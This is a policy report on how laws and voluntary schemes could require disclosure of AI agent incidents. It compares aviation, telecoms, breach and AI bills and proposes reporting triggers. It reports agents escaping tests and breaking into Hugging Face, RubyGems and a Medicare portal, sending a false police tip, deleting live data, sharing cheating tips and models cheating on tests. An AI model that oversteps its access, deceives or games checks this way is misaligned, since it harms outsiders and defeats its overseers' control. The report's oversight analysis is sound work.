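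A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter. NASA puts many of the anonymous accounts in a public database.

People who file reports also receive limited immunity. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation that involved no accident or crime, provided they reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still investigate and record the violation if it learns of it from another source, but with few exceptions it may not use the ASRS report as evidence.

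The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It is one of several American channels. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They also cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA's systems.

Wei and Heim explain that a regulator finds it hard to run such a system itself because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports. A reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or hold them responsible, but these aims tend to require opposite designs. The ASRS separates the two aims by giving the reports to one agency and leaving the penalties to another.

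An airline dispatcher who noticed an AI agent's wrong fuel estimate could report it to the ASRS today, but an engineer at an AI company who noticed an agent escaping from a test could not. The same immunity would also protect the engineer less, because the engineer has no licence for a regulator to suspend. Employees who told Reuters that OpenAI's executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki presumably feared losing their jobs more than they feared a regulator.

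### The police tip and the GitHub post

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and the OpenAI model's post on GitHub involved no medical device, car or aircraft, so none of the safety regulators' rules covered them. The tests in those rules can still help judge how serious the two events were, so the table applies them by analogy, along with NIS2's definition of a near miss.

| Test | Police tip | GitHub post |
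|---|---|---|
| FDA: would a repeat be likely to cause death or serious injury? | Arguable | No |
| NHTSA: was there a crash that injured somebody or did more than minor damage? | No | No |
| European aviation: could the event endanger somebody if nobody corrects the cause? | Yes | Hardly |
| NIS2: could the event have compromised data or a service? | Arguable | Yes |

The argument for treating the tip as dangerous is that a more convincing one might lead detectives to send armed officers to an innocent person's home. That would not happen often, but under the FDA's guidance the chance only has to be more than remote, and an agent can send many tips. Anthropic could reply that police check tips before acting on them and that this one went straight to spam. That is reasonable for a single tip, but it relies on a safeguard run by the police rather than by Anthropic.

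Under NIS2, the tip is arguably not authentic, because it appears to come from a witness but comes from an agent. However, a tip line that accepts anonymous messages gives very little assurance about their source. NIS2's mandatory rules exempt police forces, but a European force could still report such a message voluntarily.

The GitHub post is an easier case under NIS2, because it could have leaked confidential data, but a weaker one under the physical safety tests. If OpenAI had been subject to European rules, it could have voluntarily reported the post as a near miss or a very small incident. A regulator concerned with injuries would have no reason to ask about such posts, however often they happened.

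The code of practice could apply to both events, because Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. It would require them to review their risk assessments if the events cast enough doubt on those assessments. Both companies tightened their controls afterwards, as they might have done after such a review. Both also published accounts of the events, though no near-miss rule required this.

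## What regulators and other organisations learn from the reports

Most disclosure laws require a report to describe the damage, but not to explain the cause or even mention that an AI agent was involved. Most of these reports stay with the authority that receives them. Companies voluntarily published the most informative accounts of the 2026 incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let outsiders check their work.

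### What an investigator needs to know

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague task or a tool that allows too much. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the job, for example by overlooking a warning or choosing a bad plan. (The paper uses "cognitive" as a label for visible mistakes and does not assume that agents have minds like ours.)

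One failure can have causes in all three groups. PocketOS's token gave the agent far more access than its task needed, which is a contextual factor. The agent then issued an unnecessary destructive command, which is an error of decision-making. If other agents using the same model often do this, the model's training may also be at fault. PocketOS could fix the token on its own, but only the model's developer could change the training.

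Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives an example of a system factor. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods, such as exploiting a flaw to copy an answer. Hugging Face had good records of the attack but could not have learned this from them.

An investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools to tell which causes apply. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose that incident reports include the exact model and system version, the tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do, and a redacted version of the logs. The developer and operator should keep the more sensitive material in case an investigator asks for it. This includes the full prompts, the agent's written reasoning, every tool call and its result, how the agent obtained its credentials,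 and a record of recent changes to the system. For severe incidents, investigators may also need to run the same version of the model themselves.

Companies may delete this material before anyone asks for it. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident within 54 days. OpenAI still had the records of that run, but if the agent had been a customer's and subject to a 30-day limit, the records could have been deleted by then. Keeping logs for longer also creates a privacy risk, because they contain whatever personal data the agent read.

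Even with complete logs, an organisation can misjudge why an incident happened. In July, Anthropic described its agents' break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the internet they were attacking was a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards carrying on. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. A report due within days would have contained the July explanation.

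### What the laws ask for

The next table compares this list with what five reports must contain. "No" means the law does not expressly require the item, though a company may include it and some regulators may request it later.

| What an investigator needs | GDPR notification | NIS2 final report | SEC Form 8-K | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | No | No | No | No | The model |
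| Instructions | No | No | No | No | Inputs that contributed |
| Permissions and tools | No | Only if part of the cause | No | No | Only if part of the cause |
| Tool calls and logs | No | No | No | No | The chain of events and relevant outputs |
| Cause | No | Likely root cause | No | No | Root cause analysis |
| Earlier similar events | No | No | No | No | Connected patterns found in monitoring |

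Suppose a European payroll company's agent deletes 40,000 people's payment records and their wages arrive two days late. The company could tell its data protection regulator that a software error had deleted the records, and that it had since restored them from a backup and restricted access to the database. If it also gave the number of people affected, the likely consequences and a contact address, the notification would probably be complete. The regulator could not tell from it that an agent was involved. The regulator has the power to ask, but the notification would give it little reason to.

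In a NIS2 report on the same event, the company would at least have to explain that the agent had permission to delete live records. Other operators could learn from that, but the model's developer would learn less because the company would not have to name the model.

The code of practice comes closest to what an investigator needs, but it covers only serious incidents and only the developers that signed it. A developer may also know little about the operator's part in the failure. The payroll company knows which permissions it granted, and the developer knows how it trained the model, but neither has to tell the other's regulator what it knows.

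The purpose of a report affects what it should contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares report forms from the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission's form identifies the product by details such as a serial or batch number and firmware version, which suit a lift or a medical device better than an agent whose instructions change daily. Organisations use the form to report what went wrong and the likely cause, and give the definitive cause in the final report. The OECD's form includes questions about the system's autonomy and whether several systems interacted, both of which matter for agents. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

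After the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena also wanted to know whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. A report under SB 53 would not have to include this. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien suggest in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that Congress ask every frontier developer how many times in the past year its internal agents exceeded their authorised limits, and how many of those events it disclosed. Individual reports cannot provide the first figure because they omit events that companies did not disclose.

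### Do disclosure laws work?

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) is the best-known test of American breach laws. States passed their laws in different years, so the study could compare changes in identity theft between states with a law and states still without one. It used consumer complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version, which used data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

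The benefit is modest, and the measure is imperfect because many victims never complain to the FTC. The finding is still decent evidence that the laws do some of what California's legislators wanted.

The study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti is much weaker evidence about agents than about data breaches. Someone who learns that their card number has leaked can cancel the card, but a car rental firm that learns an agent has deleted its bookings can do little except reconstruct them. The study also measured only harm to the people whose data leaked. It did not test whether other companies read the notices and avoided the same mistake, which is the benefit that matters most for a new technology.

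### Why companies put so little in writing

A company may have good reasons not to produce the analysis a regulator would want. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers often direct the response to a breach so that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. Interviewees said these lawyers may tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report, and that they limit who inside the company can see the conclusions.

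Their caution has some basis. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give an investigator's report to customers who were suing it. The court noted that the bank had shared the report with dozens of employees and four regulators. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that a frank report to a regulator may reach the opposing side in a lawsuit.

The study covered conventional breaches, and its interviews cannot show how common these practices are. The incentive seems at least as strong when a company's own agent did the damage, because the company cannot present itself as the victim. A claimant's lawyer would want a finding that staff saw an alert and let the test continue. However, privilege generally protects communications and legal work but not the underlying facts, so a court could still order the company to produce the agent's logs. Experiments the company runs afterwards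 to explain the agent's behaviour are easier to keep confidential.

Congress anticipated this problem in CIRCIA. Once reporting starts, companies won't lose privilege by reporting to CISA, and litigants won't be able to use the reports as evidence. Regulators also won't be able to base enforcement solely on what a company reported.

### What telecoms reports show about duties that ignore cause

EU telecoms companies have had to report serious outages for more than a decade, whether or not an attack caused them. ENISA publishes a yearly summary of the reports. For 2021, authorities in 26 member states and two other European countries reported 168 incidents. System failures caused 59 percent of them, human errors 23 percent and malicious actions 8 percent.

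A duty to report only attacks would have missed most of these outages. The figures therefore suggest that a reporting law will cover many accidents if the duty to report depends only on how severe the effects were. The first year of DORA reports also suggests this.

ENISA's summaries of telecoms outages cannot show how many involved agents. Their main categories are system failures, human errors, malicious actions and natural phenomena, and an agent's mistake could reasonably be classed as a system failure or a human error. If agents began to cause a tenth of all outages, readers might notice only a small rise in system failures. Telecoms companies also report only outages above a certain size, so the summaries leave out agents that behave strangely without disturbing the network.

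### Who sees a report once a company has filed it

| Report | Recipient | What other organisations can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR notification | Data protection regulator | Totals, and any enforcement decision the regulator publishes |
| HIPAA notification about 500 or more people | Federal health department | An online list with the organisation's name, the number of people and the type of breach |
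| NIS2 report | National authority or response team | Any warning the authority issues |
| Form 8-K | SEC and the public | The whole report |
| SB 53 report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| AI Act report | AI Office or national authority | Usually nothing |

Only one report in the table is fully public, and it is among the least informative about causes. This is partly deliberate, because the SEC removed details that might have helped attackers.

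NIS2 has the most developed arrangements for passing on information. The authority must respond to the company, within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and give advice if the company asks. If an incident affects other member states, the authority must inform them and ENISA where appropriate. Each country also sends ENISA an anonymised summary of its incidents every three months. These summaries could show that several countries had trouble with the same kind of agent, but only if they mention agents.

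California's SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, though the state can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The yearly summary may contain little detail, because if only two developers report anything in a year, the state can hardly describe what happened without identifying them.

Arnold and Llerena find it odd that some state laws restrict the sharing of developers' assessments of their own internal use of AI. Those assessments may contain early signs of a national security problem, which state agencies usually lack the expertise and authority to handle. Arnold and Llerena are more hopeful about Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU under suitable agreements. An American regulator might learn about an American developer's agents through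 such an exchange.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some details than for others. Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw in widely used software would help attackers. It is much less dangerous to publish that an agent found and used a token with excessive permissions, and the warning could help any company that runs coding agents.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States used to have a Cyber Safety Review Board, which drew public lessons from major security incidents. A 2021 order by President Biden led to its creation, and its members were federal officials and experts from private companies. The board could not fine anyone or compel a company to hand over documents, but companies mostly cooperated, and it published three reports.

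Its last report, in 2024, covered Chinese hackers who broke into Microsoft's systems and read American officials' emails. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key. It told the board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. A company's first account can stay public after the company has stopped believing it, at least if no outsider keeps asking.

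In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. That ended the work of the Cyber Safety Review Board, including its unfinished review of Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a good case for such a board, because the evidence was split between two companies and the lessons mattered to many others. The board would still have needed OpenAI to cooperate voluntarily.

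### Public databases of AI incidents

Anyone can read the AI Incident Database, which accepts public submissions and draws heavily on news stories. Its definition covers an alleged "harm or near harm event", so it can include near misses that breach laws don't cover. The OECD's monitor automatically collects news reports of AI incidents, but its definition requires actual harm, so counts from the two sources are not comparable.

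These databases are useful for incidents that nobody had to report, such as the German wiki episode, and can show which kinds of harm recur. They provide weak evidence about causes, because journalists seldom have an agent's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities. The AI Incident Database attributed this to "distributional bias", but fuller records might have shown whether the developer had given bad instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

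A database's coverage depends on somebody noticing that AI was involved. RubyGems publicly reported an attack in May, but a database editor reading the announcement that day could not have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Incidents are also difficult to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask when repeated failures should count as one incident. The roughly 13,000 unwanted edits to the wiki, for example, could count as one incident or as thousands.

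Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society, and argue that the database needs more support from companies and governments. Of the nine safety-critical industries they studied, eight have reporting systems besides independent databases. They also recommend collecting reports from several parties to the same event. In American data on aircraft striking wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent that others had filed. Hugging Face and OpenAI likewise each held evidence that the other lacked.

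### Letting outsiders investigate

OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that reviewed the Hugging Face break-in, would publish the terms, scope and findings of their work. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee contracted to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

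OpenAI could remove information from the analysis. The investigators stated, as quoted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers could therefore judge how much the redactions mattered. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail or give the researchers access.

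METR wants much more than six days to investigate the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that investigators should be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar behaviour and run the models involved. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the break-in, which was a sensible precaution but makes such experiments harder to arrange. METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can establish the basic facts sooner.

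Anthropic's agreement with METR, which covers Anthropic's own four break-ins, is closer to this. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information. METR may also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Preparing for this work revealed a gap in Anthropic's first search, which had covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

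Giving investigators good access does not ensure that the public learns much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not about an incident, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It could also publish its main conclusions freely, but readers had to take them largely on trust. In an incident investigation, the details of how a developer trained its agent are likely to be both the most useful to other developers' safety staff and the most commercially sensitive, so the same conflict will probably recur.

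## Writing a reporting rule that reaches agent misbehaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how much to publish about their agents' break-ins. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the American advocacy group ARI and its allies argued that voluntary disclosure would keep falling short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026).

According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's AI task force also said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a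 reporting process, but its statement is not a statute, and the term "incidents" is vague.

### The bills before Congress

Two bills have detailed incident provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would regulate the most powerful models generally. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with reporting. Moran believes a separate bill has a better chance of bipartisan support, according to PYMNTS.

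| | FRONTIER Act, July version | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates, including firms that substantially modify one |
| Trigger | Unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; certain dangerous capabilities |
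| Near misses | No separate category | Serious ones that only luck prevented |
| Clock | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 7 days; faster if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
| Recipient | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in; the police if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce, which informs congressional leaders |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

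The Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The comparison covers testing and licensing but not incident reports.

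Evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard about the escaped agents without a report. Liability would give developers more reason to prevent break-ins but also more reason to keep quiet about them, so the SAFE AI Act would need a firm reporting duty as well as liability.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That clause would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because it covers risks that evaluators find rather than incidents that developers have. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

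### Amend the breach laws or write a new duty?

Breach laws already bind ordinary operators such as PocketOS, and companies know how to comply with them. Three short amendments would help. California could add destruction and loss of data to its definition of a breach. Every breach law could state that an agent's access is unauthorised if it goes beyond what the operator allowed. Regulators could ask on their forms whether an AI agent was involved.

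Small changes in the wording of a disclosure law can matter a good deal. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies had used the exemption even when thieves took the encryption key along with the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

However, no amendment to a personal data law will sensibly cover an agent stealing a price list or giving police a false tip. Those incidents require a new reporting duty based on what the agent did.

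The main objection to a new duty is duplicated filing. An American bank whose agent broke its payment service might have to report to its federal regulator, New York's financial regulator and an AI regulator. Duplication could get worse for developers too. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, presented the July version as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, but the revised bill does not override stronger state laws.

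A single office that receives all reports would solve most of this. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of accident and forwards those about chemical spills to the environmental regulator and those about train accidents to the railway regulator. A law could also let a company reuse a report it filed under another statute, provided it adds the facts about the agent.

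### Who should have to report?

Both House bills bind developers. Developers are few, can afford the paperwork, and can fix a fault for all their customers at once, but they often don't know what happened in an incident. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a faulty product had told the shop or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and only 10 percent a public authority. Similarly, people harmed by an agent will probably complain to its operator first.

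A rule that bound every operator would solve that problem, but it would also cover a florist with a booking agent. Exempting small firms, as NIS2 mostly does, would exclude the florist, but a small firm can still give an agent dangerous permissions, as PocketOS did. A better test would be what the agent can do without a person's approval. The rule could cover operators whose agents can delete live data, move large sums or act on other organisations' systems.

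Small operators could then report to the developer, which would report to the regulator. American medical device rules already work roughly like this. A hospital generally reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, which reports it to the FDA.

Outsiders also need a way to report incidents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear way to report. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report confidentially. The Commerce Department would have to review every developer's report but could choose whether to read the public's, so it might never have read a report from the volunteers who traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI.

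### Harm, loss of control, or what the event reveals

A trigger based on harm is the easiest to apply and produces the fewest reports. But as the state AI laws show, it also makes reporting depend on whether an agent's misbehaviour happens to cause harm.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this. Its four categories resemble those in the state AI laws, but it drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four categories require no harm.

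The July version's definitions do not include "loss of control", so OpenAI's loss of control could date from the first escape in May, the server takeover in July or the break-in itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the term "critical safety incident" could cause the same trouble as CIRCIA, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

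Companies can exploit this kind of vagueness. When the American car safety regulator's document requirements were unclear, manufacturers denied that faults were related to safety, according to Wei and Heim. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the fault it had disputed.

Moran's bill instead lists the behaviour that must be reported. A developer would have to report a model that appears to be trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly count. The bill exempts behaviour elicited solely by a test designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. This exemption, like the similar one in the state laws, probably would not cover OpenAI's hacking test.

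This wording could produce many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If a developer sees similar behaviour in ordinary use, it could have to file a report each time a coding agent fakes a result. The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimise undue burdens, so the department would probably have to set a reporting threshold itself, since Congress had not set one.

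Arnold and Llerena would base the trigger on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest including events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose failures of safety and security. Under this approach, OpenAI might have had to report the first escape in May. They would also let the regulator adjust the list, because an event that was surprising in 2026 may be familiar and well controlled by 2028.

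A company could still argue that nothing about an incident surprised it. The regulator could reduce that problem by turning the principle into a list of events that engineers can check in a log, so that nobody has to decide whether an agent meant to deceive anyone. The list could include an agent using a credential nobody gave it, reaching a network the operator had closed to it, or changing an outsider's system.

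Such a list would still miss harm that no single agent causes. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. They want the European guidance to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events. At a minimum, a rule should count related events together. Each of the 13,000 unwanted edits made to the German wiki in one week was trivial on its own, so a rule that assessed them separately would miss the harm.

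### Near misses: compulsory or protected?

Moran's bill would require a report if a serious incident was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as a third party's actions or luck. This clause would not apply if the developer's confirmation prompt stopped an agent from shutting down a power station. The developer would have to report if the agent failed only because the station was already closed for repairs.

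That is a sensible line for the most serious cases, because chance may not prevent the harm next time. But the clause covers only serious risks to national security or public safety, so it would not have covered the PocketOS deletion even if the command had failed by chance.

For lesser near misses, the usual approach is a voluntary system that protects the people who report them. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, but they doubt that the aviation system would transfer easily to AI. When the American railway regulator copied that system, also with NASA collecting the reports, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no trade unions to help run such a scheme.

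A bipartisan bill announced in July would make it easier for developers to share information about security threats (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). It is aimed mainly at foreign rivals copying American models, so it may not cover a developer's own misbehaving agent.

### How fast, and to whom?

An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version allows 72 hours from the time a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Even under Moran's seven-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident by 19 August, a week after its security team documented it and 22 days before it emailed Services Australia.

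Arnold and Llerena think only a small group of severe incidents needs a rapid response. If writing a full report would interfere with containing the damage, they would accept a simple notice first and the full report later. Both bills allow developers to add to their reports, which should make a short deadline tolerable.

Neither bill's incident provisions require the developer to tell the victim. This is a serious omission, because the victim is usually the one who has to replace passwords or search its servers. A model rule should require the operator to notify the victim directly within a day or so of identifying it, even if the operator does not yet know how the agent got in.

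Which government body should receive the reports depends on whether they are for learning or for accountability. In American aviation, separate agencies handle these two roles. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may be reluctant to invite reports that make its own work look bad.

Moran's bill gives both roles to the Commerce Department, but restricts what it can do with a report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information in it to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. Victims could still sue using evidence they obtained elsewhere. The government could still use a report to prevent a risk to public safety, but it isn't clear when doing so would count as regulating the developer. For example, if a report revealed a weak test environment, the developer might argue that the department could not use the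 report to demand a stronger one.

### Secrets, security flaws and the incentive not to look

Companies reasonably fear that reports will expose trade secrets or help attackers. Moran's bill exempts reports from freedom of information requests, and the FRONTIER Act gives access only to officials who need the information. Under the July version, Congress and the president would receive an anonymised summary each year from 2028.

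That is too slow to help another company with the same problem. A regulator could withhold details of the flaw in the Medicare portal until Services Australia had fixed it, and still warn other developers immediately that research agents were bypassing access blocks. Arnold and Llerena also want the government to have the power to alert vulnerable companies.

It is harder to stop companies from avoiding knowledge of incidents. Under both House bills, the reporting period starts when the developer knows or has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that never searches its logs may never have to report. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments: if a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer or worse ones.

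They propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the most diligent do not look the most dangerous. For agents, the minimum should include keeping logs for a fixed period and regularly searching them for events on the regulator's list. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only by searching old runs, and a rule that penalised the company for searching would be worse than no rule.

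### Two triggers, tested on the 2026 incidents

The two model triggers below apply to operators, including developers that run their own agents.

**Broad trigger:** the agent takes an action the operator had not authorised, and the action affects a live system or anyone outside the operator.

Under a narrow trigger, an organisation would have to report when its agent enters another organisation's system without that organisation's permission, or causes serious harm to outsiders. Serious harm means death, injury, losses above $1 million or an outage of more than 24 hours in a service outsiders depend on.

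| Episode | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Report | Report, because rental firms lost their software for 30 hours |
| Hugging Face | Report | Report |
| RubyGems | Report | Probably report, because the agents ran code on a related site and went after users' keys |
| German wiki | Report | No report, because anyone may edit the wiki |
| Medicare portal | Report | Report, because the portal had blocked the agent |
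| Philadelphia tip | Report | No report |
| GitHub post | Report | No report |

The narrow trigger covers four of the seven episodes, including all the known break-ins. It misses the wiki, where the agents' first posts appeared almost seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report about agents sharing tips for cheating might have led somebody to ask how well OpenAI was containing them, though a regulator would have had to act unusually quickly to intervene before the attack.

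The RubyGems incident was an even earlier warning, two months before Hugging Face, and both triggers cover it. Neither trigger would have helped if OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. In that case, a duty to search the logs would have mattered more than the choice of trigger.

### How many reports would there be?

The broad trigger could require so many reports that it loses its appeal. The example below assumes a company whose agents take one million actions a day. Its error rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. An error means an unauthorised action that meets the broad trigger.

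Wei and Heim cite two very different estimates of how often safety incidents cause harm, both from outside AI. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents harmed nobody. The other estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event.

| Assumed error rate | Errors a year | Harmful, at the hospital study's rate | Harmful, at one per 300 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 actions | 365,000 | About 66,000 | About 1,200 |
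| 1 in 10,000 actions | 36,500 | About 6,600 | About 120 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 actions | 365 | About 66 | About 1 |

At the middle rate, the company would file 100 reports a day under the broad trigger. At half an hour each, these reports would take 18,250 hours of work a year, or about ten full-time employees. A thousand such companies would send the regulator 36.5 million reports a year, most of which nobody would read.

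The narrow trigger would produce far fewer reports. Less than 1 percent of the incidents in the hospital study caused major harm, which at the middle rate would mean fewer than 365 reports a year. Even that figure is probably too high for agents, since most unauthorised actions are likely to be minor, such as opening the wrong file. Break-ins that harmed nobody would add to the total.

The volume of reports is therefore a good objection to requiring individual reports under the broad trigger, but not to collecting the information. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for events that are numerous and need no urgent response. A company could report narrow-trigger incidents one by one and send a quarterly summary of everything else, grouped by cause. If its 36,500 errors came from 50 recurring faults, each summary would have at most 50 entries. An entry might record that on 212 occasions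 agents used credentials they found in old files, that nobody was harmed, and that the company has since restricted what those credentials can delete.
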